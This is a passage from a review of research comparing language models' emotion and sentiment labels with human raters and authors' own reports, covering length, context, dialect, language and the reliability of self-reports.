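Ratings on a common scale avoid the problem of different label lists. *EmoLLMs* (2024) includes older results for four collections that share one scale of positive and negative sentiment. The collections were originally made to test VADER, a word-counting program. The results are correlations with people's ratings.

| Kind of text | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
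| Tweets | 0.778 | 0.560 |
| Film reviews | 0.727 | 0.709 |
| Product reviews | 0.616 | 0.601 |
| *New York Times* editorials | 0.510 | 0.419 |

GPT-4 did best on the tweets and worst on the most carefully edited writing. People tend to make their feelings obvious in tweets, whereas an editorial writer may spend paragraphs arguing a case with little emotional language. ChatGPT did best on film reviews, so the easiest genre depends on the model, even with the same scale. Judging sentiment is simpler than judging emotion, and we can't tell from these results whether GPT-4 could distinguish anger from fear in the same tweets.

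EmoBank allows a similar comparison because its readers rated every genre on the same scales. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) reports how well EmoBank's readers agreed with one another and how well VADER matched their ratings of pleasantness.

| Genre | Agreement between readers (alpha) | VADER's correlation with readers |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.35 | 0.37 |
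| Letters | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Blogs | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Essays | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Newspapers | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Travel guides | 0.23 | 0.35 |

Blogs, the most informal of these genres, are near the middle on both measures. Agreement was lowest for travel guides, perhaps because most of their sentences are mildly pleasant, with few clear differences for readers to agree on. VADER only looks up words and applies a few rules, so its scores don't show how well a language model would do. No one seems to have published scores for recent language models on each EmoBank genre, although the data are public and the test would take little compute.

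Labels for informal text aren't always noisier. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026) reports that agreement between raters on pleasantness was 0.34 in EmoBank as a whole but 0.72 for a collection of Facebook status updates. The raters and scales were different, so this doesn't show that Facebook posts are easier to judge. But a model could score higher on Facebook posts than on newspaper sentences simply because the Facebook benchmark is more reliable.

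### Newer models with longer label lists

More recent models still disagree with human labels when the list of emotion categories is long. In April 2026, Obiuwevwi, Rechowicz and colleagues asked three commercial models to label 1,000 sentences using 13 emotion categories, without giving them examples (*Quantifying the Affective Gap*, 2026).

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.9% | 0.363 |
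| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% | 0.291 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.0% | 0.159 |

The three models had similar accuracy, but Claude's macro-F1 was less than half of Gemini's. Obiuwevwi and colleagues attribute this gap to Claude's uneven use of the categories. All three models did well on sarcasm and desire but badly on love, confusion and shame.

Because the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, Obiuwevwi and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached a shared ceiling when given no examples. The dataset's labels could also explain the similar accuracies. If many of the labels are wrong or follow an unusual convention, all good models will disagree with them at a similar rate. Showing people the disputed sentences, as Niu and colleagues did, would help to distinguish these explanations. The test also covers only one dataset, so it can't show whether recent models do worse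 on one kind of text than on another.

Models also differ from people even when they have the raters' full instructions. In *What About Emotions?*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,112 sentences from app reviews with eight emotions, plus "neutral" and a category for unusable text. They adapted the emotions to app reviews, so that a bug report usually counts as sadness and a feature request as anticipation. These rules would be hard to guess without the manual, but the researchers gave all of it to GPT-4o, Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

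In Motger and colleagues' study of app reviews, kappa between each model and the human annotators ranged from 0.56 to 0.62, compared with 0.69 between two people and 0.68 between two models. The models did well on anticipation (F1 0.84) and much worse on surprise (0.29) and fear (0.36), which were both rare. The annotators had an advantage beyond the written manual, because they had all co-written the paper and had met several times to discuss their disagreements. They were unusually well coordinated, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from the app reviews themselves.

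### Therapy sessions and essays about the news

Ranking kinds of text by comparing results from different studies can be misleading. In one recent study, a model's agreement with people averaged 0.743 on therapy transcripts, while in another, agreement on essays about news stories was between 0.19 and 0.27. The two studies differed in nearly every other way too, so the gap may not come from the kind of text.

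In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) had six trained students rate nine emotions in 450 client statements from therapy, on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement between Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and the students averaged 0.743 on the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement for ratings on a scale. It was highest for disgust and enjoyment (both 0.80) and lowest for depression (0.66). The students' ICC with one another averaged 0.73.

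These ICCs describe averaged ratings, not one person's. For a panel of k raters, the usual formula for converting the panel's ICC into the figure for one rater is:

single-rater ICC = panel ICC ÷ ( k − ( k − 1 ) × panel ICC )

For six students and a panel ICC of 0.73, this gives 0.31. The students may therefore have disagreed about as much as raters in other studies, even though the published figure looks much better. The choice of model also mattered, as GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.606 on the same emotions. Chen and colleagues chose Gemini after comparing six models on the same validation data, which may have slightly inflated Gemini's score.

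People wrote the essays after reading news stories about harm to others or to nature. Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, asked models to rate six feelings related to empathy, such as compassion and tenderness, and averaged the ratings. Alpha between these averages and the essay writers' own ratings was 0.27 for Llama 3 and 0.19 for GPT-4o, but alpha between the two models was 0.80.

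One person wrote in an essay that their "heart just breaks" for people affected by a war, but rated their own empathy at 1, the lowest possible score, while the models gave 6.4 and 6.1. Another wrote a dry summary of a mining disaster and reported the maximum of 7, while both models gave less than 2. Hasan and colleagues think such ratings are careless, which is probably right for the first essay. But the person who wrote about the mine may have felt a great deal without writing about it. Three of the paper's authors, who didn't know the source of the scores, preferred the model's in 18 of 20 cases. However, these cases had the largest disagreements, and the authors could judge only what the essays expressed.

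The therapy study compares a model with trained readers of emotion, while the essay study compares models with writers' reports of their own empathy. The two studies also measure agreement differently, so we can't tell from them whether therapy transcripts are easier to judge than essays. To find out, researchers would need to ask a model the same question about both kinds of text and compare its answers with the same kind of human rating.

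### Could the models have seen the answers?

ISEAR, SemEval-2018, GoEmotions and EmoBank were all public before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. If their labels were in its training data, GPT-4 could have scored well partly by remembering them. OpenAI has not published a list of that data. Other models have the same problem. Piccolo and colleagues say the training data of the systems they tested are unknown, and *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) says the same of the open models Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, which it tests on GoEmotions.

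Seeing a text during training is much less of a problem than seeing it with its label. Many tweets and Reddit comments appear online in their original discussions, without emotion labels, whereas ISEAR's reports appear mostly as part of the dataset, which lists the emotion next to the text. Memorisation could therefore have raised GPT-4's score more on survey reports than on informal text, exaggerating the gap between the two scores, though nobody seems to have measured this.

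GPT-4 can't have memorised most of the labels and used them, because it matched the writer on only 44% of ISEAR's reports about shame and scored 0.375 on GoEmotions, but partial exposure to the labels could still have helped. Piccolo and colleagues found a suspicious result with Strands Decider 2B, a small open model that did worse than GPT-6 Luna on average (0.669 against 0.706) but much better on GoEmotions (0.651 against 0.563). They can't tell whether Strands Decider's undocumented training data included similar comments or it had learned a more suitable idea of joy some other way.

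Using new texts would avoid this problem but would not by itself solve the others. A fair test needs survey reports and informal posts labeled by the same people from the same list of labels. The social media collection by Bagdon and colleagues comes close, because the people who posted about an event also described it again for the study. Scoring a recent model on both versions against the writer's own emotion label would vary the writing while keeping the event, writer and label the same.

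## Which properties of a text make it harder to appraise?

A Reddit comment is often shorter than a survey report, belongs to a conversation that the reader may not see, and may contain sarcasm, slang or a dialect that the reader doesn't speak. Researchers have studied some of these properties separately. For each one, we need to know whether it also makes texts harder for people to judge. If a text is too short for anyone to judge, a researcher gains little by hiring people to judge it. Human readers are most worth keeping where the model's accuracy falls further than theirs.

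### Length

Ruder and colleagues sorted the 1,200 descriptions in crowd-enVENT into ten groups by length, starting with those under 100 characters, and found that longer texts had lower average errors. The rank correlation between length and error was −0.79 for GPT-4 and −0.75 for human readers. The improvement levelled off at about 400 to 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, and Ruder and colleagues recommend collecting descriptions of at least 500 characters.

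In one sentence of their discussion, they state the opposite, that shorter descriptions have lower errors. This is almost certainly a slip, because in the next sentence they explain the result by saying that very short texts contain too little information.

The correlations look strong, but they are based on only ten group averages. They show that the average error falls fairly steadily with length, but not that length is a good guide to the error on any one text. About 800 of the descriptions were under 100 characters, which leaves only about 400 for the other nine groups. With so few groups, two of them trading places in the ranking could produce a difference as large as the one between −0.79 and −0.75.

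Length mattered most for pleasantness and unpleasantness, where the correlations with length were nearly perfect for both GPT-4 and people. For most individual appraisals, the correlation was somewhat stronger for GPT-4. GPT-4 also tended to give inconsistent or empty answers to the shortest texts, but single readers had a higher error than GPT-4 at every length. When descriptions are short, these results therefore support collecting longer ones rather than replacing GPT-4 with a human reader.

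We also can't tell whether length itself caused the improvement, because people who write 500 characters may choose different events or answer the questionnaire more carefully. The stories in CAREBench average 95 words, past the point where the error levelled off. If Sun and colleagues normalised their errors by the width of the scale, as is common, a single reader's error there was 0.389 of that width, almost the same as in crowd-enVENT (1.57 ÷ 4 = 0.39). This hints that longer texts don't always help, though the two studies used different questions. A better test would shorten long descriptions and have the same readers and models rate both versions.

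### Missing context

In GoEmotions, the comment "Noooo not the booze" is labeled "neutral". Yang, Kommineni and colleagues (2023) point out in *Context Unlocks Emotions* that, without context, the writer might be turning down a drink or might have just seen one spilled at a party. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 add a sentence or two to such comments to make the emotion clear. For this comment, GPT-4 added that the writer would prefer something non-alcoholic. But the models had been told which label to convey, so the experiment can't show whether real context would have confirmed that label.

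In *Disambiguation of Emotion Annotations by Contextualizing Events in Plausible Narratives*, Schäfer and Klinger (2025) varied the context while keeping the event the same. They used Llama 3.1 (70B) to write 1,000 one-sentence events and, for each event, a four-sentence backstory for each of 12 emotions and one for no emotion. In one event, a loudspeaker suddenly goes silent. The narrator might feel guilty if they had skipped the safety checks, or relieved if the loudspeaker had been hurting everyone's ears.

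Crowdworkers judged ten of these events with and without the backstories. Context lowered their agreement, from a kappa of 0.24 for the events alone to 0.15 with backstories from a single prompt and 0.19 with backstories that Llama had planned and revised. Schäfer and Klinger still conclude that context helps, because agreement was higher when they considered only a selection of the backstories for each event. But only three people read each story, so some stories would show high agreement by chance. If the researchers selected stories because readers agreed on them, that alone would raise the agreement.

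The stories often failed to convey the intended emotion. People chose it in only 86 of 390 judgments of the revised stories, or 22%, by my calculation from the published counts. Llama, which had written the stories, gave it an average probability of 27% across the full set. The correlation between Llama's probabilities and the share of people choosing each emotion was 0.47 for events alone and 0.37 with context. Part of that drop may be noise, because each story had only three human judgments, while each of the ten events had 39.

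In a follow-up study, *Appraisal Trajectories in Narratives Reveal Distinct Patterns of Emotion Evocation*, Schäfer, Wagner and Klinger (2026) had Llama 3.3 (70B) rate the 21 crowd-enVENT appraisals after the first sentence of each story and again after each added sentence. Pleasantness rose steadily in stories about joy, but in stories about relief it fell before recovering. The narrator's responsibility fell in stories about anger and rose in stories about trust, reaching about the same final rating in both. A model given only the last sentence would miss these changes.

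Telling Llama the intended emotion changed most ratings only slightly. The largest changes were in ratings of whether the event clashed with the narrator's standards, which rose by 1.4 points for shame and 1.1 for guilt. Schäfer and colleagues take the small changes as a sign that the text alone contains enough cues. Nobody collected human appraisals of these stories, so although Llama's ratings responded to the added context, the experiment can't show whether they became more accurate.

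Context also affects how models label conversations. *Empath* (2026) describes a model that labelled messages between a crisis line's volunteers and the people who texted it. Given each message alone, the model changed its label for the texter from one message to the next 84.2% of the time. Given the preceding messages as well, it did so 63.9% of the time. The lower rate seems more plausible, since people's feelings don't usually change with every text message, but a model could also change its label too rarely. *Appraisal Theory-Informed Emotion Prediction* (Wang, Teotia and colleagues, 2026) found that eight models, tested on four collections of conversations, predicted "no change" too often.

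More context does not always help a model label emotion. In *How to Retrieve Examples in In-context Learning to Improve Conversational Emotion Recognition* (2025), including more of the conversation did not reliably improve a model's labels. Wang and colleagues found that cues about what the speaker had expected raised accuracy by up to 2.4%, while cues only about how those expectations had been violated often lowered it.

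None of these studies shows that missing context reduces models' accuracy more than people's. To find out, researchers would need to give both the same real messages, with and without the surrounding conversation, and check the answers with the people who wrote the messages.

### Missing emotion words

A text that names the emotion, as in "I was furious", is easy to label. When such words were masked in crowd-enVENT, GPT-4 still matched the writer's emotion slightly more often than a typical reader did (about 55% against 50%), so it doesn't seem to need the emotion word more than people do. Neither Troiano and colleagues nor Ruder and colleagues reports a test on the unmasked texts, so we can't tell how much masking lowered either score.

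Masked text also differs slightly from text that never mentions a feeling. In the description of the demanding customers, the last sentence becomes "it really makes me" followed by a blank, but the reader still knows that the writer named a feeling and that the customers caused it. In ordinary posts, readers often have to work out whether the writer felt anything.

The unmasked descriptions still exist, so it would be easy to run a model on both versions. Collecting human judgments of both would be harder, because a reader who has seen the emotion word can't then judge the masked version fairly.

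### Sarcasm, slang and emoji

Readers can misread a comment even when it contains emotional language. Yang and colleagues list the GoEmotions comment "I'm not crying, you're crying", which the raters labelled as annoyance. People online usually say this as a joking admission that something has moved them. If the writer meant it that way, a model that answered "sadness" would be closer to the writer's meaning than the raters were.

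Most research on sarcasm is about detecting it, not identifying what the speaker felt. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025), GPT-4o detected sarcasm from the text of the MUStARD++ video clips with a macro-F1 of 0.67, and Llama 3 (70B) scored 0.64. These scores are modest for a choice between two answers, but the models, unlike people watching the clips, couldn't hear the speaker's tone of voice.

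GPT-4o's score of 0.67 doesn't show that it detects sarcasm as well as people do, even though a person in *Sarc7* (2025) also scored 0.67 against the majority label of four others. That person had to sort remarks already known to be sarcastic into seven types, which is much harder than answering a yes-or-no question.

The evidence on emoji is similarly indirect. In *Irony in Emojis* (2025), GPT-4o and people rated how likely each emoji was to express irony. GPT-4o's ratings were higher overall and correlated with people's at only 0.28. GPT-4o associated one emoji with a teasing or mocking tone, whereas people on the Chinese social network Weibo often used it playfully. A model might therefore see mockery in a friendly post, but the study asked about emoji in general, not what a particular writer felt.

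I found no experiment that compares people's appraisals with a model's when the same event is described plainly and then with sarcasm, slang or emoji. Without one, we can't say how much of the difficulty with informal text comes from these features.

### Dialect

The clearest evidence on informal vocabulary comes from *Investigating the Effects of Valence, Arousal, Concreteness, and Humor* (Siew, Chang and Wong, 2025), which collected ratings of 283 words and phrases from colloquial Singapore English, such as "suay" (unlucky) and "paiseh" (embarrassed). Ninety local students rated how pleasant each one made them feel, and other groups rated arousal and humour. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o answered the same questions under two prompts, one calling each item a "word/multi-word expression" and the other calling it a "Singapore English" expression.

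| Rating | General prompt | Prompt naming Singapore English | Agreement between two halves of the student panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Arousal | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Humour | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

The first two columns of figures are GPT-4o's correlations with the students' ratings. Naming the dialect nearly doubled the correlation for valence, so GPT-4o must have been able to interpret many of the words but failed to do so with the general prompt. It may have treated some of them as ordinary English or as words from another language.

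The last column shows how well one half of the panel predicts the other. GPT-4o fell well short of that, but a study that hires one reader should compare it with one student. With about 45 students in each half, one student's valence ratings should correlate with the panel's average at roughly:

√( 0.92 ÷ ( 45 − 44 × 0.92 ) ) ≈ 0.45

By this estimate, GPT-4o did about as well as a single local student when given the general prompt and much better when given the specific one. The comparison slightly favours the students, who could skip words they didn't know, whereas GPT-4o had to give a number. Siew and colleagues tested isolated words, so it's unclear how far this applies to whole posts, where the surrounding words might reveal the dialect even when the prompt doesn't.

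Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) found a more worrying problem in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, which compared tweets in general American English with tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary. They scored tweets from Los Angeles for features of AAVE, then had people label 875 of them. For tweets with many such features, they used only the labels of three African American annotators who speak the dialect, because outsiders may misread phrases such as "You're a fool", which is often friendly banter in some African American communities.

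GPT-4o-mini was 2.8 times as likely to wrongly detect anger in tweets with many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) as in the others. I estimate from the published averages that its false-alarm rate for anger was about 20% in those tweets and about 7% in the others. It was also 2.9 times as likely to wrongly detect disgust in the tweets with many AAVE features, and four times as likely to miss joy.

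None of this is visible in the model's average scores. Across all emotions, GPT-4o-mini's precision was 0.57 on the AAVE tweets and 0.55 on the whole sample, and its recall was 0.69 and 0.70. A researcher who checked only these averages could conclude that dialect made no difference, then publish results in which Black users appeared angrier than they were.

Different people labelled the two groups of tweets, which could affect the comparison. The AAVE speakers generally saw more emotion than the other annotators, so using only their labels should have reduced the false alarms for anger. The difference in annotators is therefore unlikely to explain the extra false alarms. The result for joy is less certain, because annotators who see more joy give the model more chances to miss it.

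Human readers who don't speak AAVE share part of this bias. They saw more disgust in these tweets than AAVE speakers did, and profanity influenced their labels more. For joy, anger and disgust, the models agreed better with them than with the AAVE speakers. Dorn and colleagues don't report these readers' false-alarm rates, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o-mini raised false alarms more or less often than they did. Researchers have good reason to hire AAVE speakers to label tweets in the dialect, but crowdworkers who don't speak it may be little better than the model.

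Adding labelled examples to the prompt, with or without explanations by AAVE speakers, hardly changed the models' overall scores. Dorn and colleagues didn't test Siew and colleagues' approach of simply naming the dialect in the prompt.

### Language and source

The gaps between languages are even larger. *BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on emotion labels in 28 languages, giving each model eight examples. Qwen2.5 (72B) did best on average. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), a later competition run by many of the same researchers, covered these languages and a few others. Teams could train on labelled texts and combine several models. The table gives macro-F1.

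| Language | Source of the texts | Qwen2.5 (72B) | Best competition system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Written for the dataset | 0.797 | 0.926 |
| Russian | Social media | 0.731 | 0.901 |
| English | Social media | 0.557 | 0.823 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | Social media | 0.516 | 0.683 |
| Mozambican Portuguese | News and social media | 0.404 | 0.548 |
| Swahili | News and social media | 0.274 | 0.386 |
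| Yoruba | News | 0.250 | 0.461 |
| Emakhuwa | News and social media | 0.204 | 0.325 |

Qwen did worse in English than in Hindi or Russian, so its performance must depend on more than the amount of training text in a language. The Hindi texts were probably easier, because people wrote them to express emotion on a given topic and nearly 80% of the test sentences had a single label.

The source of the texts seems to matter too. Averaging the published scores, I get 0.57 for Qwen on the 13 languages with only social media texts and 0.34 on the 11 that include news. But all 11 are languages or varieties spoken in Africa, and most have much less text online than English or Russian, so I can't tell how much of the gap comes from the news writing and how much from the language.

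Two rows of the table come closer to separating them. The Emakhuwa texts are translations of the Mozambican Portuguese ones, apparently with the same labels, so only the language differs. Qwen's score falls by about half, from 0.404 in Portuguese to 0.204 in Emakhuwa. The best competition score falls from 0.548 to 0.325, even though the teams had about 1,550 training texts in each language. Translation may have blurred some of the emotions, but Muhammad and colleagues had the translations checked, and blurring is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

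Comparing Brazilian with Mozambican Portuguese gives a rougher test of how a text's source affects the score. Qwen scored 0.11 lower on the Mozambican texts, which include news, than on the Brazilian ones. Not all of that gap comes from the source, because the language varieties and annotators also differ. Even so, the gap is only about half as large as the drop from Mozambican Portuguese to Emakhuwa.

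Fluent readers probably don't have the same difficulty. When Muhammad and colleagues repeatedly split each text's annotators into halves, the two halves gave the same intensity rating more than 60% of the time in every language. This measure isn't comparable with macro-F1, and nobody tested an individual Emakhuwa reader on the models' task. But an Emakhuwa speaker is unlikely to find a text twice as hard to judge in Emakhuwa as in Portuguese.

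Of these properties, language therefore gives the strongest reason to keep human readers, at least for languages with little text online. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. The tests also cover only emotion labels, so a researcher who wants a model to rate appraisals in Swahili or Yoruba would first have to collect human ratings to check it against.

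## Do models recover what the author felt?

Three recent studies have compared models' emotion labels for social media posts with the authors' own labels. Two of them also tested human readers, and the models matched the authors' labels as well as the readers did or slightly better. Results were similar for authors' appraisals of events they described for a study. But neither models nor readers matched the authors' labels for the posts very well, and those labels also have problems.

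### Readers and models on the same posts

In *Can Third Parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 social media users in the United States to upload screenshots of posts they had written in the past year and select every emotion they believed each post expressed. The users labelled 729 posts, choosing from the 27 emotions in GoEmotions plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. Five models labelled the same screenshots: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

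Li and colleagues combined each group's labels by majority vote. Agreement with the authors' own labels was low to fair, with kappa between 0 and 0.45 depending on the emotion. Agreement was highest for emotions such as anger, love and sadness, and lowest for realization, relief and approval. In the table, precision is the share of a group's labels that the author had also chosen. The last column is the sum of the published label frequencies, which omit annoyance.

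| Who labelled | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Labels per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | | | | 2.3 |
| Five models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3.5 |
| Three readers who shared the author's background | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 1.8 |
| Three other readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 1.6 |

The long list of emotions explains only part of the disagreement. When Li and colleagues merged the 28 labels into seven broad groups, macro-F1 rose to 0.54 for the models, 0.47 for the matched readers and 0.45 for the other readers. Many labels were therefore in the wrong broad group, a more serious error than confusing joy with excitement.

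### Did the models win by assigning more labels?

The models identified half of the authors' labels, while the matched readers identified 29%. Precision was the same, so the models did better only because they assigned nearly twice as many labels.

The models' extra labels must have contained real information about the posts, because the models assigned more labels than the matched readers without being less precise. If the readers had added emotions at random until they had as many labels as the models, their recall would have risen only to about 0.35, and their precision would have fallen to about 0.23.

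The readers may have noticed more emotions than the table suggests, though, because they were instructed to select only those they were reasonably confident about. The models' prompt, which Li and colleagues reproduce, required a yes or no for every emotion on the list, and this may have led to more yes answers.

The voting probably lowered the readers' scores too. An emotion counted only if most of a group chose it, and people with 28 options can easily pick different words for the same feeling. The models agreed with one another more, so they would have lost fewer labels in the vote. When Li and colleagues scored matched readers one at a time, average recall was 0.39 and precision was 0.32. They averaged these figures over posts instead of emotions, so the comparison with the table is only rough. It would be fairer to ask people and models how likely each emotion was, then compare the same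 number of top choices from each.

Extra labels matter a lot when a study measures how common an emotion is. Authors reported realization in 9.5% of their posts, but the models assigned it to 28.4%, so at least 66% of the models' realization labels must have been on posts whose authors didn't report it. The models also labeled joy almost twice as often as the authors did (33.2% against 17.6%). They labeled only 1% of posts neutral, compared with 6.3% for the authors.

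### Does it help to know the author's background?

Readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race were slightly better than other readers at identifying what the author felt. Their macro-F1 was 0.04 higher when Li and colleagues used majority votes. When the researchers scored readers individually, matched readers had an average F1 of 0.30, against 0.28 for other readers, a statistically significant difference. Because the study combined the three traits and had few people in each subgroup, it can't show which trait mattered. Matched readers did at least as well as the models on grief, sadness and curiosity, but worse on most other emotions.

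Li and colleagues also gave the models the author's age group, gender and race. The models still had to judge what the author expressed, rather than play readers with various backgrounds. Age, gender and race are weak evidence of what a particular post meant to its author, and the change in F1 was statistically significant but too small to be useful. The median score per post stayed at about 0.40.

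### The posts that others misread

Two of the researchers then read the posts on which other people's or models' labels had an F1 below 0.2. Some contained few emotional words. One post introduced a pet dove and included a smiley, and its author reported feeling love, excitement and optimism. Other posts depended on context that readers didn't have, such as the rest of a Reddit discussion or something only the author knew.

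A third group of authors chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional. One advised a stranger to give someone space after an argument and wished them luck. Others labeled the reply "caring" and "optimism", but its author reported no emotion. Kind words may just be good manners, and neither a reader nor a model can easily tell from one reply whether the author felt the emotion.

Some errors are harder to excuse. One author wrote about feeling emotionally numb and having few people to talk to apart from a therapist. The author reported embarrassment and sadness, but others labeled the text "approval".

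### Guessing the word the author used

In Li and colleagues' study, people looked back at their own posts and chose labels from a list. In EXPRESS, the Reddit corpus with 251 emotion words, the label is the word the author wrote at the time. Shu and colleagues had 14 models fill in 52,632 gaps without a list to choose from.

The simplest score is the share of gaps in which the model gave exactly the author's word. Shu and colleagues also compared the words' meanings using the NRC Emotion Lexicon, in which crowdworkers had linked thousands of words to eight basic emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and to positive or negative sentiment. This gives each word a profile of ten yes-or-no answers. A strict score counts only identical profiles, while an F1 score gives credit for partial overlap. For example, if the author's word has "yes" for fear, sadness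 and negative, and the model's has "yes" for fear, anger and negative, there are two hits and two errors:

F1 = 2 ÷ ( 2 + ½ × 2 ) = 0.67

| Model | Exact word | Identical profile | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with four similar examples | 36.4% | 43.6% | 0.738 |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 38.8% | 0.711 |
| RoBERTa | 31.8% | 36.9% | 0.658 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 26.8% | 34.1% | 0.667 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 26.4% | 33.8% | 0.675 |
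| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.7% | 28.5% | 0.629 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 10.2% | 16.7% | 0.532 |
| Random profile | | 0.1% | 0.322 |

GPT-4o's 31.3% is well above the 6% or so that a model would have scored by always answering "happy", the most common hidden word. But Shu and colleagues didn't have people fill in the same gaps, so we can't tell whether a human reader would have done better. They acknowledge that people might be unable to predict some of the words without more context.

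RoBERTa is far smaller than GPT-4o, but it matched GPT-4o on exact words while doing clearly worse on F1. Its developers trained it to fill in missing words, so it may be good at predicting which words people tend to write after "I feel". This suggests that the exact-word score partly measures something other than understanding.

Some posts also contain a clue to the answer. In one, the author had won a film role with no acting experience. The hidden word, which followed "Feeling", was "afraid", but "now am scared" was still visible later in the post. The models may also have seen some of the original posts, including the answers, during training.

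On 1,000 posts, GPT-4o did no better with more text, getting 34.8% of the words right from extracts averaging 353 words and 34.6% from full posts averaging 1,353. Asking models to think step by step lowered most of their scores, though GPT-4o's barely changed. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, which became much more common for the three Gemma models.

### When a different word isn't a misreading

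Many of the models' errors were near-synonyms of the correct answer. The three best general-purpose models often wrote "grateful" where the author had written "thankful", "afraid" for "scared" and "excited" for "thrilled". They also tended to choose milder words, such as "angry" for "furious" and "afraid" for "terrified". The difference between "afraid" and "scared" would rarely matter to a psychologist counting frightened people.

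The profiles were meant to solve this problem, but they don't do it reliably. Shu and colleagues list "afraid" for "scared" and "grateful" for "thankful" among the most common profile mismatches, so even these pairs counted as wrong on the stricter measure. They also list "angry" for "furious", although they say elsewhere that the two words have the same profile. The average F1 penalizes such mismatches less, because near-synonyms usually share most of their profile.

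Other errors are real differences in meaning. One author's sister had survived a dangerous pregnancy complication, and the author was upset about what might have happened without the right care. The model wrote "relieved" where the author had written "sad". Both feelings make sense in that situation, but the model replaced a negative feeling with a positive one.

Shu and colleagues asked three experts with doctorates in psychology to compare GPT-4o's word with the author's for 213 posts where the two had different profiles. The experts didn't know which word came from GPT-4o. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89. They judged the two words equally good for 5 posts and reached no majority on 22. The experts agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa 0.21).

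These judgments show that GPT-4o's words were plausible, but not that the authors had misdescribed themselves. When the experts preferred the author's word, they most often said that it fitted other words in the post. They were more likely to say that a word was suitably specific, or matched a published definition of the emotion, when they preferred GPT-4o's. One expert preferred GPT-4o's "frustrated" to the author's "numb" because the author described other emotions too, although the author had ended the post by saying they felt "just numb".

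### When people post something other than what they felt

None of these labels is a direct record of feeling. Li and colleagues asked authors what their posts expressed, and the hidden words in EXPRESS are what authors chose to tell strangers. Bagdon and colleagues had authors separately label the emotions they felt during the event and those they expressed in the post.

In about 10% of posts, the main emotion expressed differed from the main emotion the author felt. This ranged from 2% of posts expressing joy to 15% of those expressing disgust. Authors often left out negative emotions they had felt but rarely added emotions they hadn't, perhaps because some feelings are less acceptable to share.

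Readers and the trained CLIP model both had trouble with posts that hid the author's feelings, even though readers had to name the expressed emotion, not the felt one. Compared with all posts, macro-F1 was 0.25 lower for readers and 0.21 lower for CLIP. Part of the drop may be because few of these posts expressed joy, and F1 tends to be lower for rare categories. But readers' F1 for anger also fell by 0.21, and anger wasn't rare among these posts.

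Even across all the posts, readers agreed with one another more than with the author.

| Comparison | Macro-F1, six emotions | F1 for joy |
|---|---|---|
| Reader with reader | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Reader with author | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Majority of three readers with author | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL with author (text and image) | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| CLIP with author (text and image) | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The problem is clearest with joy. Readers usually agreed about which posts were joyful, but the authors often chose a different label. Readers may have seen only the joy in some posts about a happy surprise. The majority vote was barely more accurate than a single reader, as we would expect if readers make the same mistakes.

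Much of the information readers lacked was about the event. When Bagdon and colleagues trained and tested CLIP on the authors' descriptions of the events instead of the posts, its macro-F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.60, but its appraisal ratings hardly improved. Human readers also did better when they understood what had happened. Their macro-F1 was 0.61 in the quarter of cases where their account of the event was closest to the author's, and 0.34 in the quarter where it was furthest away. This second result is weaker evidence that readers needed facts about the event, because clearer posts may also be easier to judge in other ways.

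### How far can we trust authors' labels?

Authors can label their own feelings carelessly, even though only they can observe them. Li and colleagues paid each person $2.50 to upload and label at least five posts, with 28 options for each. Two of the researchers later looked for labels that clearly didn't fit the post, and a third settled their disagreements. This check flagged 9.2% of the posts.

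The researchers sensibly kept these posts in the study, because they had only the text to go on, and a label that looks careless to them could accurately report something the author didn't write down. They also found it hard to agree about which labels were careless. They gave the same answer for 89% of posts, but if each flagged about 9%, they would have agreed on 83% by chance, which makes kappa only about 0.34. Most of the flagged posts were among those that others had badly misread, so some of the models' apparent errors may be the authors' labeling mistakes.

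The timing of self-reports may also matter. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compares two collections of recorded speech. In MuSE, people spoke for about two minutes and rated their valence and arousal straight afterwards. In IEMOCAP, actors rated themselves after watching recordings of their performances. The table shows agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The measure is similar to correlation but also penalises differences in level and spread.

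| Comparison with the speaker's own ratings | MuSE | IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Observers, valence | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Observers, arousal | −0.18 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-20B, valence | 0.34 | 0.40 |
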